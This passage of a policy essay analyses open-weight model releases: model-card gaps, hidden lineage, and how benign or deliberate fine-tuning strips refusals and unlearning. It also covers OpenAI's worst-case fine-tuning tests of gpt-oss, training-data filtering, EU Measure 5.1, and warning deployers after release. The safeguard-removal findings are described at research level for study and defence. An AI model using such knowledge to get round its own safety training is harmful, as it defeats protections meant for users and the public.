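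However, these results come from keyword counts. The researchers took twelve risk categories from a framework by the American standards agency NIST, gave each a list of keywords, and recorded a category as present if a card contained at least one of them. Some of the keywords are very broad. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's "strong coding capabilities" would therefore count as covering both CBRN risks and information security. The lists can also miss relevant text, since they don't include "jailbreak", "toxic" or "limitation". A keyword count can't distinguish a tested claim from a stock disclaimer, or a true claim from a false one. The 75.2% is probably a generous estimate of how many popular cards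 discuss safety at all, and the lack of a link with popularity is a finding about the cards' vocabulary more than their quality.

Smaller studies of the cards' content had similar findings, though. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that the 100 cards it examined often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth, while covering architecture and computing requirements much more thoroughly. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular cards, of which 17 had a block of example code and 12 had material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Builders can usually learn from a popular card how to run the model, but they are less likely to learn when they shouldn't rely on it. Chae and colleagues similarly criticize safety sections that warn of harmful content without describing what the developer tested, how the model failed or under what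 conditions. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information" is true of every language model, so it doesn't help the start-up decide whether this one can sort patients.

### Missing ancestry

Even a detailed model card may not say which other models shaped the model it describes. A model can inherit behaviour through its weights, as the hobbyist's model does from the releaser's. It can also inherit behaviour without sharing weights, if its developer trained it on text another model wrote or used another model to grade its answers. As a result, people downstream can't tell whether a model's refusals and safety behaviour come from its own developer or from another system, a problem Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage".

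Suppose the releaser in the triage case trained its chat model partly on answers from a closed model that routinely told people with symptoms to see a doctor. The chat model would copy that caution. The start-up would notice it and might mistake it for a safeguard that the releaser had designed and tested, but nobody in the chain would know which symptoms it covered. The hobbyist's medical questions and answers might have come from yet another model and include its mistakes.

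Builders see only the first kind of inheritance in the Model Documentation Form. Its "model dependencies" field, which both builders and authorities receive, covers models that the developer modified or fine-tuned. The form also covers models used to generate synthetic data, but only authorities can request that answer. For this second kind, builders depend on the public training-content template. There, the European Commission asks providers to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data, including through distillation (training a model to imitate another's outputs) and AI feedback. Providers of exempt open releases must complete this template too, so on paper EU law covers much of the hidden inheritance. In practice the answers are often poor. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that providers used ambiguous language about synthetic data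 despite the explicit fields, and the Phi-4 file scored below 9% for transparency in that section.

Records of shared weights are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models named a parent model in their metadata. Some of the remaining 70.4% were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. Uploaders fill in the field themselves, and according to *modelDNA* (2026), the record of which models were fine-tuned from which is "almost entirely on the honor system".

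*modelDNA* describes a tool that samples a model's weights, reduces them to a fingerprint and compares it with those of other models, so it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Earlier research showed that signs of common descent can survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. In principle, then, the start-up or a hosting platform could trace the compressed medical model back to the releaser's original even if both uploaders had left the parent field blank. The tool's designers consider a false accusation of copying worse than a missed match, so it may leave some real links unreported. Comparing weights is also unlikely to show that the releaser copied another model's outputs, because no weights passed between the two models.

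### Lost and outdated cards

The hobbyist who uploads the medical model creates a new page with an empty card, which includes nothing from the original page unless the hobbyist copies it. Suppose the releaser wrote in the original card that it had tested the model only in English and never on medical questions. The hobbyist writes two paragraphs about the new training data and a score on a medical exam. The person who compresses the model adds a line about file size, and the inference provider lists only a name and a price in its catalogue. The start-up then chooses a medical model with a good exam score. The copyright notice is also missing, although the releaser did everything the Code required.

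Chae and colleagues call this documentation decay, but they don't measure how often it happens. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* gives indirect evidence. In its sample of linked datasets, models and applications, 18.4% of the models and 66.5% of the applications had no README, the file that holds a model's card on Hugging Face. An application's README doesn't have to repeat the model's card, so the gap doesn't prove that anything was lost, but it suggests that documentation is scarcest close to the end user.

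Copying the whole card can be worse than dropping it. If the hobbyist pastes in the releaser's card unchanged, the start-up reads detailed safety results for a model it isn't running, and fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour the releaser measured. A careful builder who finds an empty card at least has a reason to ask questions. A copied card also goes out of date when the releaser corrects the original. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites earlier research that found that documentation on Hugging Face was hard to maintain and version control was poor, even before copies are considered.

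Article 53 doesn't fill this gap. The hobbyist is almost certainly not a provider under the Commission's guidelines, and the releaser's documentation covers only its own model. The start-up could write to the releaser and receive a thorough reply within 14 days, but that reply would describe only the original model. A closed developer has an advantage here. Its documentation may be just as vague about medical use, but it describes the model its customers are calling and reaches them through their existing accounts.

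### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues propose a template for a "safety card" that assumes the releaser can't control who gets the model or see how it is used. It also assumes that others will fine-tune the model and upload it again, and that documentation will get lost or go out of date along the way. The card would accompany an acceptable use policy and a licence, which would set the rules because a description of the model can't set them.

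Most of the template covers four subjects:

- **Heritage.** The developer lists parent models and, separately, any model that influenced this one through generated data, imitation or feedback. It also states what that influence affected, such as general ability, style or refusals.
- **Alignment.** For each stage of safety training, the developer records whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model, and from which one. If an AI model gave the feedback, the developer adds how much of it people checked.
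- **Observed behaviour.** The developer reports how the model responded to direct harmful requests, rephrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns and jailbreaks. Separate checklists cover medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety.
- **Gaps.** The developer describes known failures and lists what it didn't test.

Benchmark scores are optional because the researchers think a builder can't interpret a model's safety properties without knowing which other systems shaped them. A notice near the end of the model card limits the card's safety findings to this release. Anyone who modifies the model is supposed to update or replace the card, repeat the safety tests after significant changes, and avoid copying the original card word for word.

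In the triage case, one of the most useful entries might be the box under medical content where the developer has to state whether it evaluated the model on scenarios involving medical harm. The start-up would learn more from a "no" there than from a page of general warnings, and the releaser could tick the box without knowing the start-up existed. The start-up would also learn from the heritage section whether the model's cautious manner came from somewhere else.

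The main weakness is that hobbyists would have to complete several pages of tables and run new safety tests for models they made in their spare time. The template strongly recommends this but cannot enforce it. Chae and colleagues' draft licence would require modifiers to state in an accompanying card that they had changed the model, which is much less work. They also suggest that platforms could copy heritage information to derivatives automatically. That would preserve each derivative's lineage and perhaps a link to the original card, but it could not supply test results if nobody had tested the derivative.

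### Cost, honesty and whether anyone reads it

Stricter disclosure takes developers time, and critics fear it would discourage small teams and researchers from releasing models at all. Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure is a light burden compared with restrictions on use, and that weak voluntary practice may lead governments to impose heavier rules. The training-content summaries offer some evidence that small teams can manage disclosure. The highest grades in the AI Accountability Lab's tracker went to small open developers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. But those developers are organised teams, and describing one's own data takes less work than testing a model against several kinds of attack, so the grades don't show that a lone modifier could manage the full safety card.

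Developers also have an interest in making their models look good. Chae and colleagues accept this but argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the model card, use policy and licence all have to agree. This reply is weak, since the same company writes or chooses all three and can keep them consistent without testing anything. Developers can also give empty answers on a form. In the Phi-4 file, the answer to the training summary template's question about publicly available data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits and community testing. This is more convincing, and open weights help because outsiders can test the original model without the releaser's permission.

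The most important objection for builders is that they may not read the card. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices mostly fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues cite this argument but reply that those failures concern ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers, and that a card should be just detailed enough to put readers on notice. The distinction is reasonable for the start-up but doesn't help the clinic, and the template is long for a document meant only to put readers on notice.

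The audit by Chae and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that capable developers choose models partly by their safety documentation. If they did, the better-documented models should have more downloads, but the audit found no such pattern. Developers may choose a model for its performance and read the card afterwards. Chae and colleagues propose controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave. Giving teams the same model with different cards and comparing what they build could settle the matter.

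## What a releaser can know about a model that others will retrain

A safety card describes the model that its developer tested. In the triage case, patients get their answers from a different model, because the hobbyist retrained the original and someone else compressed the result. Meeting duties to assess and disclose risk is therefore harder for a releaser than keeping good records, because when it publishes the weights it has to decide what it can honestly tell people about models that nobody has made yet.

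### Known, knowable and foreseeable risk

A risk is known if the releaser has evidence of it, from its own tests or from published research. It is knowable if the releaser lacks that evidence but could get it before release with existing methods at reasonable cost. It is foreseeable if a competent developer could anticipate that kind of harm, even if no one can measure it yet.

The three often overlap, but not always. Suppose the chat model in the triage case underrates chest pain when a patient writes in Portuguese, and the releaser has tested it only in English. That risk is knowable, since a short test would reveal it, but not known. The releaser can also foresee that someone will fine-tune the model for medical use and that the new model may get children's doses wrong, but it can't measure the error rate before the new model exists. Open-ended testing also sometimes finds a fault that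 nobody had reason to expect, so the fault was knowable but not foreseeable.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* relies on the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" but doesn't define it in the glossary. Signatories have to explain to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. A recital extends the risk assessment to the software that others may build around the model and the computing power they may run it on, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The chapter also lists the release strategy, and how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails, among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory that publishes weights therefore can't limit its assessment to the model as released.

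The releaser can do all this without knowing who its deployers are, but it needs a realistic idea of what people will do to the model. Research on fine-tuning can provide some of that.

### How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour

The hobbyist in the triage case wants better medical answers and is not trying to change what the model refuses to do. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intended it. In 2026, Tse and colleagues cited that study as their evidence for the problem and added that current safety infrastructure does not adequately address it.

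The effect makes sense if safety training changes a model only superficially. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, partly by fine-tuning. If the refusals are part of such a wrapper, further training on almost anything could disturb them.

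In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how harmless fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards. They used several methods to keep small language models from showing knowledge related to biological threats, then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One of the methods, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working, and the suppressed knowledge came back. Models that had never learned the material knew no more about it after the extra training than before.

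Other safeguards can be just as fragile. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues list both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks as ways to bring out harmful behaviour, even in models that were relatively safe at release. The person fine-tuning the model may not notice the loss of safety, which standard evaluations often failed to detect in research cited by Özcan and colleagues. After seeing a better score on a medical exam, the hobbyist could publish the model without realising that anything else had changed.

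These results show that accidental damage can happen, but not how often or how bad it usually is. The models O'Brien and colleagues used were small and had no training as chat assistants, and the 2026 publications mostly review earlier experiments. The experiments measured refusals or dangerous knowledge, and none tested whether fine-tuning on medical questions makes a model less likely to send a patient with chest pain to hospital. That seems plausible, since developers train models to refuse requests and to refer patients to hospital in similar ways, but a releaser that warns of it should make clear that it is extrapolating.

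Some closed developers have a version of the same problem because they sell fine-tuning as a service. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists such services from OpenAI and Google, and several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used them or similar ones. But the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still test or withdraw it.

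### Why the releaser has to consider many derivatives

Some people remove safeguards on purpose. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with every one. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder. Most users don't have to do this work themselves, because one skilled team can publish an altered model for everyone else to download.

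Some open-weight models refuse little even before anyone retrains them. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Refusal training matters more for open-weight models because it remains after publication while many other safeguards do not, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

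*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a releaser who evaluates model A, which others then turn into derivatives A₁ to Aₙ. Some of these might fail the evaluation that A passed, but no mechanism exists to evaluate them before use. The gap between what the releaser tested and what people run grows with each generation of derivatives. The clinic in the triage case uses a second-generation derivative.

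A releaser therefore has to consider a range of models. The risk of deliberate misuse depends on the most dangerous derivative that someone could realistically make, because one copy is enough to cause harm. An honest builder cares more about the typical derivative. If nine out of ten medical versions of a model keep its caution and one loses it, a builder needs to know those odds, and a test of how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model won't measure them.

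The worst case also depends on who modifies the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose expertise and computing power rival the developer's own. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should describe the adversary before they run an evaluation, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang's description covers technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Committing to it early makes it harder to choose a conveniently weak adversary after seeing the results. The description is also a reasonable substitute for knowing deployers' identities, since the releaser can state what kind of adversary it tested against without knowing who will download the model.

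Few developers seem to evaluate open models with all this in mind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, miss the risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. They published these approaches in May 2026, after all the models had come out, so the result describes common practice and doesn't show that anyone ignored an agreed standard.

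### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm mainly by checking how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, which they never released, to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

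The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They then compared the altered copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which it expects a model to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

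| Area | Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology, the same tests | Three open-weight models | Generally the most capable |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | o3 and DeepSeek R1-0528 | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing |
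| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Human experts | Below the experts |
| Cybersecurity | o3 | No better on any test |

On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer the written questions, while the altered copy scored above the human expert baseline. Publishing only the zero would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about what the model could do once altered. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks.

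The results helped answer two questions that OpenAI asked before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

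They also acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because they didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way. As a result, they probably underestimated what those models could do at worst and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because their training data were small and incomplete, their tools were basic, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

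O'Brien and colleagues point out that adversarial testing can provide only a lower bound on the worst case, because an untried method may always work better. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe such tests as giving tighter upper bounds on what someone could extract from a model. OpenAI's team proved that the score they reached is possible, but not that nobody else will reach a higher one. The test is still far more informative than a refusal rate, and a stronger simulated attacker makes it more convincing.

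The conclusion is also specific to mid-2025, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the models available then. They expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. SaferAI has since placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. Today's releasers therefore need their own tests. A large company can afford to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget, but a university group can't, so much of the same risk is foreseeable to the group without being knowable at reasonable cost.

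### Filtering hazardous material out of the training data

A releaser can also try to limit what its model's derivatives will be able to do. If a model never learns something dangerous, removing its refusals won't expose that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

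The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the topics they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps. Existing safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given after training. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it could use the passage about as readily as an unfiltered model could. A model connected to a search engine may therefore find what its developers kept out of its training data. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the team tried withstood an attack that used both further training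 and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, which reduces how much the model adds.

They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the equipment and skill to run a few hundred. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since developing the dataset behind their test, along with its evaluations, reportedly cost more than $200,000. Their evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't show how well filtering would protect a frontier model.

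OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, and found no clear difference in biological ability. Half a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, which may explain the contrast with the other study. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend heavily on how developers filter, and complain that model cards often omit the details needed to compare methods.

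O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts found in a small share of documents but not general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. This makes it a poor way to prevent the hobbyist's accident. A triage assistant has to know about heart attacks, and removing documents could not guarantee that it always takes chest pain seriously.

### Lower thresholds and the marginal-risk reply

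Many developers set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. Tse and colleagues propose that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a closed model. The developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk with account checks and monitoring, while an open release reaches every kind of user at once, including those able to make the model more capable.

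They leave the size of the margin to an overall judgement that also takes account of society's defences, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. The margin should also depend on what the releaser has measured. If it has tested only the released version, the margin has to cover everything that fine-tuning might add. If it has measured a strongly altered copy, as OpenAI did, the score already includes some of that added danger. Applying the full margin would then count that danger twice, although the releaser would still need some margin for better attacks and the lack of monitoring.

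The main objection to stricter treatment is that a release may add very little danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much releasing an open-weight model raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged this way. If three equally capable models can already be downloaded, withholding a fourth gives up its benefits and barely hinders an attacker.

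This is a good argument about a single release, but it is weaker for a series of them. Suppose developers consider any model acceptable if it scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Requiring each new model to pose less risk than the strongest open-weight model already available would prevent this build-up. Zhang adds that developers need a shared baseline for these comparisons and often struggle to establish one.

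Marginal risk also matters little in deciding whether a releaser should disclose a fault. If other models give equally bad advice about chest pain, that may be a reason to let the releaser publish its model, but the start-up that chose the model still needs to know about the fault.

### Whether an open-weight releaser can meet Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". If this required safeguards to survive every attempt to remove them, no open-weight releaser could comply.

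The more natural reading of "sufficiently" in the Code is that how robust mitigations need to be depends on what would happen if they failed, since their purpose is to keep systemic risk acceptable. Reading the reference to release strategy as permission to expect less of open models, because less is technically possible, doesn't fit the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Public weights make it more important for safeguards to survive fine-tuning, since the developer can't add new ones to copies that people have already downloaded.

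On that reading, a model that stays below the danger level even after strong fine-tuning doesn't need refusals that nobody can remove. OpenAI made this kind of case for gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned model would pose an unacceptable risk, refusal training can't satisfy Measure 5.1, however well it performs in tests of the released version. The releaser would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model or keep the weights private. Filtering the training data might be enough to keep out some biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where harmful and defensive skills are closely linked.

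Other parts of the Code support this interpretation. The European Commission requires a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for mitigations that people circumvent or deactivate. Signatories also have to compare the model's systemic risks with mitigations in place against those of the fully elicited model, meaning one whose full abilities testers have tried to bring out. A releaser can do all of this before publication without knowing who will deploy the model. In effect, Measure 5.1 helps a releaser decide whether to publish the weights.

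A releaser could easily comply in form only, by describing its refusal training and reporting that the original model resisted a set of hostile prompts, without ever testing an altered copy. The Future of Life Institute's table records no tamper-resistant safeguards for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. That doesn't prove a breach, because the table isn't an assessment under Measure 5.1 and a model that is harmless without safeguards doesn't need durable ones. But a releaser that claims its model is harmless without them needs worst-case results to support the claim.

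Measure 5.1 does little to help the clinic because it covers only models with systemic risk. The risk that a triage assistant misjudges chest pain is far smaller in scale than the risks the Code specifies.

### What the releaser can disclose at release

Research over the past three years has shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a releaser can't credibly claim to be unaware of this risk. The releaser can disclose it without running any tests, but a warning that applies to every open-weight model gives the start-up little to act on. More specific statements need evidence, and some are more likely than others to remain true after someone changes the model.

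| Statement at release | Evidence needed | How far it applies to a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a certain share of harmful requests | Tests of the released model | Not reliably; someone has to test again |
| The model has a particular fault | Tests or user reports | Often, unless a modifier fixes it |
| Refusals fell by a certain amount after ordinary fine-tuning | Tests of several sample derivatives | To similar changes, as a rough guide |
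| A specified kind of attacker did not reach a danger threshold | Worst-case testing | Until someone uses better methods, data or tools |
| The training data excluded a hazardous subject | Records and tests of the filtering | Until someone supplies the material in training or during use |

The third of these statements would help honest builders most. A releaser could fine-tune its model on a few common kinds of data, such as medical questions, legal documents and computer code, compress some of the resulting models, and repeat its safety tests on each version. This would cost far less than imitating a well-funded attacker. If the model refused 95% of harmful requests before medical fine-tuning and only 70% afterward, the hobbyist and the start-up would have a concrete reason to check their own versions. The releaser could run a similar test on advice about urgent symptoms, which the refusal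 experiments don't cover.

Even then, the releaser would know about a class of derivatives, not the particular one the clinic uses. The hobbyist's data may be worse than the releaser's sample, and the later compression may interact with it in ways nobody tested. Only someone who has the finished model can measure these effects. The releaser can make this easier by publishing its safety tests with the weights, so that the hobbyist or the start-up can run them and compare the results with the original scores.

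## Warning deployers and withdrawing a model after release

A releaser may learn of a fault only after publication. Suppose that, six months after release, complaints lead the releaser in the triage case to test its chat model in Portuguese, and it finds that the model underrates chest pain. The releaser has little contact with deployers and little control over the released model, so it would struggle to warn them or withdraw the model.

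### Colorado's duty to warn "known deployers"

Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, included an explicit duty to warn. The act covered high-risk AI systems, which help make important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending and health care. Developers had to disclose risks of algorithmic discrimination (roughly, unlawful unequal treatment by such a system) to the attorney general and "all known deployers". According to a bill summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2024), they had 90 days to do so after discovering that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, or after receiving a credible report of it from a deployer. A triage assistant that gives Portuguese speakers worse advice could plausibly fall under this duty.

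The start-up built the assistant, so it is the most obvious developer. It is less clear whether the act also covered whoever released a general chat model. A later Colorado bill would have excluded anyone offering an AI system with open model weights from the definition of "developer". Its sponsors presumably thought the act might otherwise apply to people who release models.

Colorado repealed and replaced the act before anyone had to comply with the clause. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* had moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the original act will not take effect. Courts are therefore unlikely to decide what "known deployers" meant. But other legislatures may borrow the phrase, and it is hard to apply to a releaser who has told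 the attorney general about a fault but knows of no deployers.

### What a releaser owes when it knows of nobody

Read literally, the clause requires nothing more of this releaser, because it has told every deployer it knows. The wording supports this reading, since the clause covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks but only "known" deployers. This suggests that legislators considered what developers should anticipate and chose not to include deployers that developers should have identified. The literal reading also spares the releaser a duty it can't perform. Other deployers might still learn of the fault, because the attorney general is told about it and could publicise it.

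This compliance doesn't serve the duty's purpose, though. Warnings are meant to let deployers correct a faulty system or stop using it, but the clinic goes on using the assistant. A report from a deployer wouldn't help much, because it would make only that deployer known to the releaser, who would then have to warn a company that already knows about the fault. The literal reading can still be legally correct, because a releaser can satisfy a statute without making the clinic any safer.

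Alternatively, "known" might imply a duty to find out. Otherwise a developer could reduce its duties by keeping no customer records, which legislators probably didn't want to reward. American courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. A releaser could also learn a lot in a day by searching Hugging Face for derivatives and reading inference providers' catalogues. However, the clause didn't mention a search or specify when a developer could stop searching. To find the clinic, the releaser would need customer lists from companies it has no contract with. Deliberate ignorance also usually means avoiding a particular fact that one already suspects, whereas most releasers lack names because people can download the files without giving one.

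The literal reading is the most convincing, provided that "known" includes everyone the releaser's staff already have on record, such as support customers, companies that host the model by arrangement, and builders who have written in with questions. Few large releasers would then have no known deployers. If the inference provider in the triage case were on record, the releaser could send it one email, and the provider could pass the warning to the start-up through its existing customer account.

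### The 2026 replacement

Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, regulates automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the law drops its predecessor's framework on algorithmic discrimination and keeps only duties of notice and disclosure. Developers must still give deployers documentation and notify them of material updates.

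PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* reports that these updates include changes to a system's limitations or risk mitigation, and that public release notes are enough only if the developer also notifies each deployer directly. The law firm Finnegan describes the same condition. This is stricter for a releaser than the old clause, because "each deployer" isn't limited to the deployers it knows. A releaser that corrected its model and only posted release notes would not meet the requirement.

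A court might read "each deployer" to mean only those the developer supplied directly, or it might decide that a general chat model isn't a decision-making technology. But a releaser that counts as a developer can no longer rely on the word "known".

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. A releaser that publishes an honest notice probably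 won't be an early target, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Reaching deployers without a list

A releaser has several ways to warn people it can't name.

| Channel | Who could receive the warning in the triage case | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the model page | The hobbyist, on a return visit | Software can download the weights without anyone opening the page |
| Email to registered downloaders | The hobbyist, if the releaser asked for an address | Everyone later in the chain got a different file from someone else |
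| Public announcement | Anyone who happens to see it | The start-up may not know which model its own derives from |
| Entry in a vulnerability database | Anyone whose tools check the database | A renamed copy may not match the entry |

The model page and the mailing list both depend on people passing the warning along. If the hobbyist, the person who compressed the model and the inference provider each had an independent 50% chance of passing it on, the start-up would have a one-in-eight chance of hearing about the fault. A database entry can reach the inference provider or the start-up directly.

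Open-source software developers have long relied on such databases, because the maintainers of a popular code library rarely know who uses it. When they find a security flaw, they publish an advisory, and the flaw receives an identifier in a public catalogue such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Companies run scanners that check the names and versions of their software components against the catalogue and flag any matches. In December 2021, maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library built into a vast number of programs. They had no list of users to write to, but companies with an inventory of their software could check whether they were affected.

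This system would be harder to use for models. The hobbyist chose the name of the clinic's model, and compression has changed the file, so a scanner looking for the original would not find it. Uploaders often leave the parent field blank, though tools such as modelDNA could find some of the missing links. The start-up would also need a register that covers faults like bad advice about chest pain, because CVE is for security flaws.

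Even with a match, the start-up wouldn't know whether its own model had the fault. A faulty line of code usually stays in a software component until someone changes it, but fine-tuning can remove a model's fault or make it worse. A useful advisory would therefore include a short test, perhaps fifty Portuguese descriptions of chest pain, each with the urgency a doctor assigned to it. The start-up could run the test in minutes without telling the releaser anything.

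Public warnings can also help attackers. Software maintainers often keep the details of a flaw private until they have a fix, which most users then install from a common source. A releaser that found an easy way to make its model assist with cyberattacks would gain less from waiting for a fix, because many copies would never receive it. It might do better to tell large inference providers privately before publishing the details. The chest-pain fault is of no use to an attacker, so the releaser has no reason to delay that warning.

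### The Cyber Resilience Act's rules for unknown users

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, has separate rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, encourage developers to handle and report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

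Manufacturers have heavier duties than stewards. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If a manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the authorities may do so. A steward must inform users only when a severe incident affects the systems it provides for developing the software, such as a server used to build it.

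The Act's reporting article has applied since 11 September 2026. The separate article on stewards applies from the Act's general start date, 11 December 2027. On a strict reading, manufacturers already have to report, but stewards do not yet.

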